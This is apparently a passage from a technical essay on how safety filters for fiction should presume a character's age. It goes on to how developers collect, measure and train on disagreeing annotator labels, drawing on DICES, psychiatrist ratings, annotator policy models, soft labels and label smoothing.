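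xAI kept the idea of clear intent. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 31, describes the company's most basic safeguard as training models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes that risk severe harm to others. The June 2026 version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* widened this to "criminal or dual-use activity", but clear intent remained the standard. Both documents are mainly about weapons and large-scale violence, so they are weak evidence of how Grok now handles a character's age.

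### Presumption and burden of proof

Lawyers have precise terms for the choice xAI made in its instructions. A presumption is the conclusion a decision-maker adopts until evidence overturns it. The burden of proof is the duty to supply that evidence, and the standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. A criminal court presumes innocence, puts the burden on the prosecution and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

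Legislators can shift part of the burden of proof to the accused. Under section 107 of the 2026 Act, the prosecution must establish what a reasonable person would think of the image. An accused who relies on a defence, such as never having seen the image and having no cause to suspect what it was, must prove it on the balance of probabilities. The Home Office accepted that this engages the presumption of innocence but argued that it was proportionate. One of these defences depends on real age, which a fictional character doesn't have. People who took part in the act shown can escape liability if they prove, among other things, that nobody in it was actually under 16.

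A safety rule needs a default for characters whose age the story doesn't give, and it will have one whether or not anybody writes it down. If annotators picture an adult whenever no age is given, a classifier trained on their labels will treat those characters as adults, even if the developer never decided that it should.

The presumption of innocence is a weak basis for treating every character as an adult until proven otherwise. It protects people from punishment, and declining to generate a paragraph of text does not punish the user. The analogy is stronger if the company uses the same label to close accounts or report users to the police. A developer could sensibly require more evidence for those actions than for declining to write a scene.

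### Six characters under two presumptions

Suppose a rule bans sexual content about minors, and its author is choosing between two presumptions. Under an adult presumption, the classifier treats a character as an adult unless the work clearly establishes an age under 18. Under a minor presumption, it treats the character as a minor unless the work clearly establishes an age of 18 or over. Either presumption applies when evidence of age is missing or conflicting, because in both cases the work doesn't clearly establish whether the character is an adult or a minor.

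| What the work provides | Adult presumption | Minor presumption |
|---|---|---|
| A stated age of 34, and nothing that conflicts with it | Adult | Adult |
| No stated age, but a career as a judge, retirement and grandchildren | Adult | Adult |
| No stated age and no cues: a person waiting for a train | Adult | Minor |
| No stated age, but a place in the last year of school | Adult | Minor |
| A stated age of 25, with the build, speech and daily life of a child | Adult | Minor |
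| A stated age of 40 and an office job, in a cartoon that gives everyone large eyes and a round face | Adult | Depends on whether drawing style counts as evidence |

The presumption makes no difference for the first two characters, because the evidence of their ages is good. The pupil may be 17 or 18, so the adult presumption lets the character through even though many readers would picture a minor. The evidence is missing for the person at the station and contradictory for the 25-year-old. Missing evidence is common because stories are incomplete. Conflicts as stark as the 25-year-old's are less common and usually deliberate.

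### The case for presuming adulthood

Authors seldom state their characters' ages. If a rule presumes that characters are minors, a love scene between two married accountants might fail because the passage doesn't give their ages. A writer using a chatbot could add the ages, though the prose would be somewhat worse, but a novelist can't add them to a published book. A filter that applied this rule to existing books would therefore remove much ordinary adult fiction.

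The minor presumption also treats some adults badly. Many adults are short or have soft features, and some live with their parents or need help with everyday tasks because of a disability. If a rule counts those traits as signs of childhood, writers can never give an adult character with those traits a love life. Some animation traditions also give large eyes and round faces to grandparents as well as children, so a rule that treats this style as evidence of youth would flag nearly every adult in such a work as a possible minor.

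The Supreme Court's concern for serious art supports the same conclusion. According to the syllabus of *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, teenage sexuality has been a theme in art and literature for centuries. A filter that examines one scene at a time and presumes the worst cannot take the rest of the work into account. A private company is free to be stricter than a criminal statute, but a few companies' filters may affect what a very large number of writers can produce.

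### The case for presuming minority

On the other side of the argument, a classifier that mistakes an adult character for a minor denies the user a scene, whereas the opposite mistake means the system produces sexual content about a child, which the company has banned outright and which, for images, may be criminal. A developer who thinks the second error is far worse has good reason to treat characters of doubtful age as minors.

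A user writing a new story can also easily supply the missing evidence, because the user controls the facts of the fiction and can give the character a career, a mortgage or twenty years of marriage. Requiring some evidence of adulthood is a modest demand when the user can meet it in a sentence or two.

A stated age is limited as evidence because it takes only a few keystrokes to add and does not change how a character looks or behaves. If it settled every conflict, the rule would forbid very little, because anyone could satisfy it without altering the content that the rule was written to stop. The British impression test avoids this problem because it is based on what the image conveys as a whole. In the fifth row of the table, the case for the minor presumption is hard to argue against because the age of 25 is the only adult thing about the character.

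### Splitting the presumption

The two arguments are persuasive for different rows, which suggests that a single presumption for every kind of uncertainty is a mistake. A better rule would presume that the character is an adult when the work contains no sign of childhood, and a minor once it contains a substantial one. After that, only the work as a whole could establish that the character is an adult, and a stated age would not be enough on its own. Drawing style would count only if it set the character apart from the adults in the work.

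The rule classifies the person at the station as an adult, and the pupil and the childlike 25-year-old as minors. The office worker is also an adult, since large eyes don't indicate youth in a cartoon where everyone has them. The rule will still misclassify a 19-year-old college student as a minor if the passage mentions only a classroom and a teacher. If a story has no age cues, the rule may count a character as an adult even though the author imagined someone who was 16.

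Judging a character's age only when the content is sexual reduces the harm from the first kind of mistake. A school story, a novel about a difficult adolescence or a non-sexual account of surviving abuse should pass without any decision about the characters' ages. A system that runs its age detector on everything and blocks whatever scores as young would block children's books because their characters are children.

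The rule also depends on words such as "substantial" and "childlike", which its author will have to explain with examples. One annotator may take a character's simple speech as a sign of childhood, while another takes it as that of an adult learning the language.

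## Collecting judgements and finding out why they differ

When two annotators interpret a character's simple speech differently, a developer can't tell from the labels alone whether one of them misread the passage, the rule's wording allows both answers, or the passage leaves the character's age unclear. Each cause needs a different fix, so an annotation study has to collect more than labels.

### Choices in an annotation study

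Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers about their own projects. All ten had to choose between experts, crowd workers (people who do short paid tasks online), language models, or some mixture. They considered experts the best annotators but often could not afford them. Some found that models made fewer errors than people, but that the errors were harder to explain. The right choice depends on what the label is meant to record. If it records how readers picture a character, crowd workers can provide it but a model cannot, however sensible its answer, because the model is not a human reader. If it records whether a text follows a company's policy, only someone who knows that policy can apply it reliably.

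The next choice is how many people label each item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation. That is enough to catch occasional mistakes, but the label on a divided item then depends largely on which raters were picked. If 40% of readers would picture a character as a minor, a random panel of three will have a majority for "minor" about 35% of the time, a panel of five about 32%, and a panel of 101 about 2%. Soft labels need large panels too, since three votes can only produce shares of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

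Annotators also need to know how much text each label covers. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had labeled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The researcher's team labeled longer stretches of testimony instead of single sentences because they expected this to raise agreement. But a stereotype that came up three times in one exchange then counted only once, so the labels didn't capture repetition, which the researcher believed affects listeners.

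Finally, the form needs an option for annotators who cannot decide. GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels, let them mark an item as very unclear, which they did in 3,411 of 211,225 rows, or about 1.6%. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) argues that this answer records that the annotator could not make the judgment, so it differs from both a denial of every emotion and a missing label. A blank is harder to interpret. One annotator in the same paper named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and such sparse labeling can look like disagreement with people who label more freely.

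### Cohen's kappa

Teams usually measure annotation quality by agreement, partly because they can compute it without knowing any right answers. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 items. Each marks 10 as unsafe, but only five items are marked unsafe by both.

| | Annotator B: unsafe | Annotator B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Annotator A: safe | 5 | 85 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 items, but both call nearly everything safe, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa (1960) corrects for this with the same formula as Fleiss' kappa, (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where P is the observed agreement. With two annotators, Pₑ is the agreement expected if each kept their own rate of "unsafe" labels but assigned them at random. Here both would say "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 of the items and "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9, so Pₑ is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90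 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

Random labeling would have produced agreement on 82 items, so the annotators reached eight of the 18 further agreements possible. Between them they flagged 15 items as unsafe, but both flagged only five of those. If each had marked 50 items unsafe and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80. Kappa depends on how common the unsafe label is, so it is risky to compare values from datasets with very different proportions of unsafe items.

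Researchers have no agreed passing mark for kappa, and Harvey and colleagues stress that high agreement does not make labels valid. If every annotator labels every text in a dataset "adult" by default, kappa is undefined, because the expected agreement is 100% and the formula divides by zero.

### Who the raters are: the DICES dataset

DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) has enough raters per item to study disagreement in detail. Its most balanced part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each of 123 raters in the United States judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving the same answer throughout, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

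The raters answered 16 questions about each reply with "yes", "no" or "unsure". A rater's overall verdict was unsafe if any answer was "yes", unsure if at least one was "unsure" and none was "yes", and safe otherwise. Just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The 6% understates how often raters were unsure, because a verdict with any "yes" counts as unsafe even if the rater answered "unsure" to other questions.

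The racial groups ranked differently depending on how agreement was measured. Latine raters agreed with one another most by a reliability coefficient, but White raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. This is probably because White raters chose "safe" more often than other groups, which raises raw agreement just as it does in the 100-item example.

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analyzed ratings of all 1,340 DICES conversations by 252 raters from the United States and India. They used multilevel regression to estimate the effects of the rater and the conversation together. Race and gender interacted, with especially strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. The severity of harm affected ratings in every racial group, particularly among Indigenous and South Asian raters. Only ten raters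 were Indigenous, so the finding about them needs replication.

In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user got back. About 70% of Black raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. A companion analysis of the same data gives 71% and 44%. There were 25 White raters, so the difference between 36% and 44% is two people, and percentages for such small groups call for some caution. Both analyses show a large gap between Black and White raters, which a majority vote would omit because it would record only that most people found the reply unsafe.

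### What experts know and what they dispute

DICES also has labels from trust and safety experts, who write rating guidelines and oversee evaluations. In *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) compared those labels with the majority vote of the 104 crowd raters.

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

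The raters' majority and the experts disagreed on 34% of conversations, and in most of those the experts were stricter. Applying Cohen's formula to the table gives a kappa of 0.32. Wang and colleagues also used a related measure that compares individual raters with the experts instead of taking a majority first, and it was only 0.20. It varied little by race, from 0.16 for White raters to 0.22 for Latine raters. Race therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how closely a rater will match the experts overall, though it can matter a great deal in a particular conversation.

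Part of the gap between experts and crowd raters comes from knowledge of company policy. The experts labeled a friendly exchange about Fourth of July fireworks unsafe because it discussed regulated goods. Few people would expect that label without having read the policy, and American firework laws vary by state. Both groups cited policy-specific guidelines about equally often, but tended to apply them to different conversations. The experts also cited bias about inherited attributes in 24.6% of conversations, compared with 11.6% for the crowd raters.

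The pattern of answers within a topic can suggest why the crowd and the experts differ. On gendered and sexist conversations, their agreement was almost nil (0.08), yet the crowd's answers were fairly consistent from one conversation to the next. Random error or confusing content would probably have made those answers vary more, so a difference in standards is more plausible. On conversations containing personal insults, the share of raters who answered "unsafe" varied widely between conversations, which fits ambiguity or confusion better.

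Wang and colleagues treat the experts and the crowd raters as having different kinds of expertise. The experts know the institution's rules, and the crowd raters know from experience what hurts people like them. That is reasonable, but it does not show that experts would agree among themselves. In DICES, one expert gave each gold rating and a pool of five then verified it, but verifying a rating is much easier than reaching the same one independently.

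In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists independently rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align how they applied them. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the scales, and a common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor.

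Agreement was worst on the boundaries scale, which rated how clearly the response acknowledged the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high scores only when the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

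Disagreement was also greater on some of the most dangerous topics. Ratings differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.598 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 points for those that might punish behavior related to ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed categories, although in their own data the average was slightly higher, at 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations.

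They conclude that the psychiatrists followed coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies. The boundaries scores and the interviews support this well. The harm scores are harder to interpret, because the paper describes 5 in one place as the best score on every scale and in another as the most harmful score on the harm scales. The panel had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it cannot show how psychiatrists in general would disagree. But the study refutes the assumption that hiring qualified people and training them together will produce a reliable gold label.

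### What annotators write when they can explain themselves

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, asked 637 people to rate the safety of AI-generated images and gave them an optional comment box. Each of the 1,000 images came with the prompt that had produced it. The annotators commented on about 17% of their ratings, leaving 5,372 comments.

Many raters had not labeled what the researchers wanted them to. The instructions were to prioritize the image, but some raters judged the prompt, and others distinguished a racist prompt from the harmless picture it had produced. Some treated technical flaws as harm, and one read a distorted face as a sign of pain. Another 168 comments expressed confusion about the query or the picture. A developer who saw only the harm scores would have mistaken many of these responses for opinions about safety.

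The annotators gave the image two scores from 0 to 4, one for how harmful they found it and one for how harmful they thought others would find it. White annotators averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, while Black annotators averaged 1.09 and 1.23. If annotators see only the question "Is this harmful?", each has to choose whether to answer for themselves or for others, and some of their disagreement will come from that choice.

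The comments are good evidence that these misunderstandings occur, but not of how often, because they are not a representative sample of the annotators' reasons. A third of the annotators left no comments, while 14% left more than 20 each.

### Three causes and their remedies

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate three causes of disagreement.

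Annotators sometimes make mistakes, such as labeling the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. Many safety datasets make this mistake more likely by providing one label for the message and reply together. The remedy is clearer instructions, better training and checks on the work.

Annotators may disagree because the policy's wording is unclear. If a policy bans "offensive language" without specifying whether a history lesson may quote a slur, two careful annotators can give the same lesson opposite labels. The policy's author has to decide what the rule covers, because retraining the annotators won't help.

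Annotators may also disagree about what is harmful because they have different values, even when they understand a rule in the same way. Developers then have to decide whose judgment the label should represent and whether the system needs a single answer.

Unclear wording and different values are hard to separate, since making a policy clearer usually means choosing between values. The psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries involved both. One sentence in the rating guide could have settled whether a response must mention that it comes from an AI, and all three psychiatrists could then have applied that rule. Jafari and colleagues object that settling such disputes would require an expert to abandon a clinical philosophy. That is true if the label is supposed to record the expert's own opinion, but an expert can apply a rule without endorsing it.

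Mistakes probably explain only a minority of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that over 30% of the examples in two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers contain disagreement, and that pure error explains fewer than 25% of those. Managers often assume that error is the main cause. Harvey and colleagues describe research in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, even though widespread disagreement usually points to a problem with the instructions or the items.

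### Annotator Policy Models

Asking annotators for their reasons takes time, and people are often wrong about why they made a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's rules from the labels alone, using what they call an Annotator Policy Model. The method has four steps:

1. Build a list of concepts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, went through BeaverTails, a public dataset of messages and chatbot replies, and listed every word or phrase relevant to safety. After merging similar entries, the researchers had 483 concepts, such as "weaponry" and "drug acquisition".
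2. Mark which concepts each text contains. Another program turns the text into a row of 483 zeros and ones, with about ten ones on average. The row records what the text mentions, without judging whether the mention is harmful.
3. Fit a simple model to one annotator's labels, so that it predicts "safe" or "unsafe" from the row.
4. Repeat this for other annotators and compare the models. A rule that appears in one model but not in another suggests where the two people differ.

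The researchers tried two kinds of model in the third step. One gives each concept a weight and computes

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wⱼxⱼ))),

where xⱼ is 1 if the text contains concept j and 0 if it does not, wⱼ is the concept's weight, and b sets the probability for a text with no concepts. The weights cannot be negative, so a concept can make a text more likely to count as unsafe but never less. The other kind is a list of rules, any one of which is enough to flag a text. The list for GPT-4o's own labels flags a text that mentions weaponry, or explosives, or both a type of drug and an exchange of goods or services.

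The researchers checked that the method recovers real differences by telling GPT-4o to label texts once as "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and once as "Bob", who considers drugs safe. As expected, Alice's model relied on drug concepts and Bob's on weapon concepts. Differences between real annotators will usually be much subtler.

The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of over 80%, but across five language models acting as annotators and two datasets, the fitted models predicted between 71% and 83% of new labels correctly. They reached 90% or 91% only on BeaverTails' original human labels. A fitted model can also have high overall accuracy and still miss many texts that the annotator called unsafe. When the annotator was a small Qwen model, the rule list caught just 47% of the BeaverTails texts that the annotator had called unsafe. A listed rule is therefore a useful clue to how an annotator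 judges, but a rule's absence is weak evidence that the annotator does not follow it.

Every pair of the five language models gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the BeaverTails texts, including pairs from the same family. The researchers asked only for "safe" or "unsafe" and gave no policy, which may explain some of the disagreement. The models are also older. Still, a developer who switches from one judge model to another under similar instructions should expect some labels to change.

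On DICES, the method revealed three ways individual raters differed from the expert labels. Some raters flagged a conversation when the user had behaved badly, even if the chatbot replied safely. Oesterling and colleagues classify this as a mistake because the task was to judge the reply. Others flagged replies that changed the subject without rejecting what the user had said, or that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute these two habits to unclear policy because the guidelines did not specify whether such replies were acceptable.

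They also fitted models to each demographic group's majority labels. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered kindly before asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered the reply unsafe, while raters from Generation X or older were more likely to accept it. In another, college-educated raters objected to a reply about tea for a cough that could be taken as medical advice, while raters with less education did not. These examples illustrate what the method can find, but they are too few to establish what any generation thinks about misinformation.

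The fitted rules show what annotators disagree about, but the researchers have to infer why. Someone who flags a safe reply to an abusive user may have misread the form, or may believe that a chatbot should not continue such a conversation. The analysis also used ratings from all 123 people, apparently including the 19 whose work the dataset's creators had rejected, so carelessness could explain part of the pattern. The simplest test would be to restate the instruction to the raters who flagged safe replies and have them label the same conversations again. If the flags disappear, they were probably mistakes.

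### When the item settles nothing

Two annotators can read the instructions correctly, apply a clear policy and share the same values, and still disagree because the item lacks the information needed to judge it. Harvey and colleagues call this impossibility and distinguish it from ambiguity, where the instructions cause the disagreement. One of the psychiatrists explained that the right response to a distressed message depends on who sent it, so each rater had to imagine a patient, and different raters might imagine different people.

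Harvey and colleagues suggest reprocessing the data or filtering it. Reprocessing works when a fact is hidden from the annotators. If chapter one gives a character's age and the annotators received chapter nine, the developer can supply chapter one. But the developer has nothing more to supply about the person waiting for a train in the rain. Filtering out such texts makes the dataset tidier, but the classifier will still receive texts like them in use, so it is better to keep them and give them their own label, such as "the text does not settle this".

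An Annotator Policy Model would probably miss the problem. The three-line story mentions nothing related to age, so its row would have no 1s in the relevant columns, and the fitted model would default to "safe". A guess made for lack of evidence would look the same as a considered judgement. The demographic comparisons have a similar weakness. Xu and Jurgens point out that ambiguous language can lead different groups to interpret the same text in systematically different ways. Two groups that agree about every rule may therefore still disagree about a character because they make different assumptions about what the text leaves out.

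Collecting more votes is not enough to show why raters disagree. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persisted as researchers collected more ratings. A persistent split is unlikely to be random error, but it could come from the policy's wording, the raters' values or the item itself.

Statistical models can help narrow down why judgements differ by separating variation between items from variation between annotators. This can help show whether to look more closely at a few texts that divide everyone or a few people who always dissent. But the result depends on what counts as an error. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), item ambiguity was the main source of item-level error when the reference was a shared consensus label. When the reference was each annotator's own self-evaluation, disagreement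 mostly reflected stable personal tendencies.

Asking people to label the same item again some weeks later can expose guesses, because someone without a reason for an answer may not repeat it. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported it.

These checks all miss texts on which every annotator makes the same assumption. If all the annotators picture an adult, both today and when asked again next month, there is no disagreement to analyze. The form therefore has to include questions about the evidence. Annotators could mark the words that support their answer. If most of them mark nothing, the text probably doesn't establish the character's age. They could also say whether a later chapter could reveal the character to be 16, or 30, without contradicting the text. If both are possible, the text leaves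 the age open, however confident the annotators feel. Letting them select every answer they consider reasonable, known as a response set, serves a similar purpose.

People press an "unsure" button when they are tired, when they don't understand the rule and when the text lacks the information they need. A form is more informative if it separates these cases with three answers: "I don't understand the question", "I can't decide" and "The text doesn't give enough information".

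### Preserving error and prejudice

A developer who keeps every dissenting vote will keep some that are errors and some that are prejudiced. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement in DICES from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. They also cite research that traced bias against African American English from annotators' labels into models that detect hate speech. A soft label would keep that bias, because it records the share of votes each answer received.

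A majority vote offers little protection against a prejudice that most annotators share. The vote turns the prejudice into the gold label and removes the evidence that anyone objected. If the developer keeps the individual votes, someone can at least find the problem later, and the developer does not have to train on all of them.

Developers can remove careless work without using disagreement as the test. Labeling a long conversation in a few seconds is evidence of carelessness, whatever the label. Frequent dissent is much weaker evidence, because a careful member of a small minority will also dissent often. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* used unusually high disagreement as one warning sign, but excluded no one until each flagged rater's answers had been inspected.

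Prejudice is harder to filter because a prejudiced annotator may be attentive and consistent. A developer can test for it by showing an annotator the same statement in two dialects, or about two religions, and checking whether the label changes. If it does, and the policy treats both versions alike, the developer has grounds to discount those labels, no matter how many people gave them.

Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the rules unique to underrepresented groups to the model of the majority's labels, so that it flags content that any group considers harmful. This would catch harms that most raters overlook. But rules in their system can only make a text count as more unsafe, so one group's hostility to a dialect or a religion would also enter the model, and no other group's rules could cancel it. Someone would have to read each rule and decide whether to include it.

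## Training on judgements that disagree

Suppose ten annotators read a passage about a pupil in the last year of school, and seven say the character reads as a minor. The developer has checked for careless work and prejudice and found neither, so the split remains. A classifier learns by comparing its scores with a target, so the developer has to decide how to set that target from the ten votes.

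### Majority vote and dropping disputed items

A majority vote sets the training target to the more popular answer, such as "minor", and discards the margin and who dissented. This does little harm when the property has a true answer that most annotators can find. A tied vote produces no majority. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest on learning from disagreement in which the organizers broke ties at random whenever they needed a hard label.

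Some developers leave items that annotators disagree about out of the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues cite an example from 2009. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but the classifier must score close cases without having trained on any.

In *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025) took tweets that five annotators had each labeled as offensive or not, and sorted them into unanimous cases, 4–1 splits and 3–2 splits. They then fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on 1,800 tweets from one group, or on two or three groups together.

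| Training posts | Accuracy on all test posts |
|---|---|
| Unanimous only | 75.8% |
| 4–1 only | 77.0% |
| 3–2 only | 74.0% |
| Unanimous and 4–1 | 80.3% |
| Unanimous and 3–2 | 79.3% |
| 4–1 and 3–2 | 82.5% |
| All three | 84.2% |

Among the models trained on two groups, the one trained without unanimous posts did best, even when the test posts were unanimous. Mildly disputed posts seem especially useful, perhaps because they show the model where the boundary lies. The case for keeping the 3–2 posts is weaker. Adding them to the other two groups raised accuracy by about four points but also enlarged the training set by half, and any extra posts might have helped.

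Filtering by agreement also keeps items such as the story about the person waiting for a train, where annotators may agree on an answer even though the text doesn't determine it.

### Soft labels

A soft label turns the seven votes into a target of 0.7. The usual way to train on either kind of label is to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which for a yes/no question is

L = −[t ln s + (1 − t) ln(1 − s)],

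where s is the classifier's score for "minor" and t is the target. The hard label sets t to 1, which removes the second term, while the soft label sets t to 0.7 and keeps both.

| Score for "minor" | Loss against the hard label | Loss against the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

With the hard label, raising the score from 0.70 to 0.95 cuts the loss by more than four-fifths, and raising it to 0.99 cuts the loss further. With the soft label, both changes increase the loss, because the three votes for "adult" add more to it as the score approaches 1.

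The reason is how training adjusts the score. If z is the model's raw number for "yes" minus its raw number for "no", the loss changes with z at the rate s − t, where s is the score and t is the target. With a hard target of 1, this rate is negative at every score below 1, so the model can always reduce the loss by becoming more confident. With a target of 0.7, the rate is zero at a score of 0.7 and positive above it, so more confidence beyond that point increases the loss. A hard label on a disputed item therefore pushes the model toward overconfidence for as long as training continues.

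The smallest possible loss against this item's soft label is 0.61, the entropy of the votes, which measures how evenly they split. A loss of 0.61 is therefore perfect on this item but would be poor on a unanimous one. For this reason, Leonardelli and colleagues warn against comparing cross-entropy between datasets.

Training on majority votes can make a classifier more overconfident than training on one randomly chosen annotator's label per passage. Imagine a thousand similar passages, each of which 70% of readers would label "minor". If one randomly chosen reader labels each passage, about 300 labels will be "adult", and the classifier's predicted probability of "minor" will settle near 0.7. If a large panel votes on each passage, almost every label will be "minor" and the prediction will move toward 1. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes a method that deliberately uses random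 sampling, drawing a fresh hard label from the annotators' votes each time the model passes through the data. On average, the method minimizes the same loss as soft-label training.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared hard and soft labels on one image dataset and two text datasets in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They measured the gap between the model's distribution and the annotators' by KL divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the votes. (For a score of 0.95 on the pupil, the divergence is 0.93 − 0.61, or 0.32.) Soft labels reduced the divergence by 32% on the images and by 13% and 16% on the texts. The abstract gives 32% as the average, but the paper's results average about 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on one text dataset and hardly changed on the other two.

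Soft labels can improve accuracy more when the items are ambiguous. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points to accuracy on a set of ambiguous images, on top of the gain from replacing the original labels with new majority votes.

### How many annotators soft labels need

A soft label from ten people is a rough estimate. If half of all readers took the pupil for a minor, a panel of ten would produce seven or more votes for "minor" about 17% of the time.

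Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how much this imprecision matters for training. The study used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with 100 people's judgements of whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained models on soft labels from random subsets of those people and tested them on new pairs. The tests measured the KL divergence between the models' scores and the full distribution of votes. They also measured the correlation between the entropy of the scores and the entropy of the votes, which is higher when models are more uncertain about the pairs that divided people more. The table shows what share of the improvement from hard labels to 100-person soft labels the models achieved with each number of annotators.

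| Annotators per item | Matching the distribution | Identifying disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

About ten annotators were enough to match the distribution well, but identifying disputed items took 20 to 50. Kohli explains that KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few votes can estimate. Entropy also depends on the smaller shares, and a panel of three will often miss a minority view.

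The same pattern appeared on 990 DICES conversations. Three raters achieved 90% of the improvement in matching the distribution but only 62% of the improvement in identifying disputed conversations. Kohli calls this test exploratory and does not expect the exact numbers to carry over to other tasks. The budget may also be slightly too low, because the study used all 100 people's votes on a separate set of pairs to decide which version of each model to keep. The study also held the number of items fixed, so it doesn't show whether a developer should spread 10,000 labels over 1,000 passages or 5,000.

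A cheaper idea is label smoothing, which makes every hard label a little less certain without collecting more votes. The target for the winning answer becomes

1 − α + α/K,

where K is the number of possible answers and α sets the amount of smoothing. With two answers and α = 0.6, the target for the pupil would be 0.7, the same as the soft label. But the target for a character whom all ten annotators called a minor would also be 0.7, so the model gets no information about which of them is the close call.

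Kohli tried five amounts of smoothing, up to α = 0.5. The correlation with human disagreement stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, about the same as with hard labels, while soft labels reached 0.64. The heaviest smoothing matched the annotators slightly better than soft labels on the most disputed third of the pairs, but on the clearest third its divergence was more than twice as large. Soft labels kept their advantage when Kohli trained on 80 of the annotators and tested against the other 20, so the models had not just learned the habits of particular people.

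A developer with a small panel can also add a fraction of an imaginary vote to each answer. Adding half a vote to each turns a 3–0 result into 0.875 instead of 1, which allows for dissenters the panel missed. In Kohli's tests with ten annotators, a version of this correction closed nearly all the remaining gap in matching the distribution, but it did not significantly improve identification of disputed items.

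The developer could instead ask each annotator for more than one answer. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) had individuals spread probability over several answers, and *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) built soft labels from annotators' stated confidence. The first method gave better training labels when there were few annotators, but once the researchers counted annotation time, it was unclear whether it was better than collecting hard labels from many people. One annotator's confidence is also a poor substitute for the judgement of another annotator with different assumptions. If three annotators are each 90% sure that the pupil is a minor, their averaged label will be 0.9, no matter how many other annotators would disagree.

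### One output per annotator

A soft label of 0.7 doesn't show which three annotators dissented. To keep that information, a developer can train the model to predict each person's vote. Xu and Jurgens describe a common design in which one shared network processes the text and a separate output for each annotator predicts that person's label. The training loss adds up the errors over every label an annotator gave. For large crowds, another design represents each annotator by a list of learned numbers, which avoids building thousands of separate outputs.

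Such a model can represent an annotator's stable habits, such as treating any mention of school as proof of childhood. It needs enough labels from each annotator to learn those habits, and it has no output for someone who did not take part. The developer also still needs a rule for combining the ten predicted votes, and averaging them produces another soft label.

Predicting each annotator's label can still help in predicting the distribution of labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later contest in the same series, with datasets on irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference. It had one task for predicting the distribution and another for predicting each annotator's label. The three best systems on the first task all predicted individual labels and then combined them. Examples of an annotator's earlier labels greatly improved the overall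 winner's system, while demographic details made almost no difference. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity improved its system.

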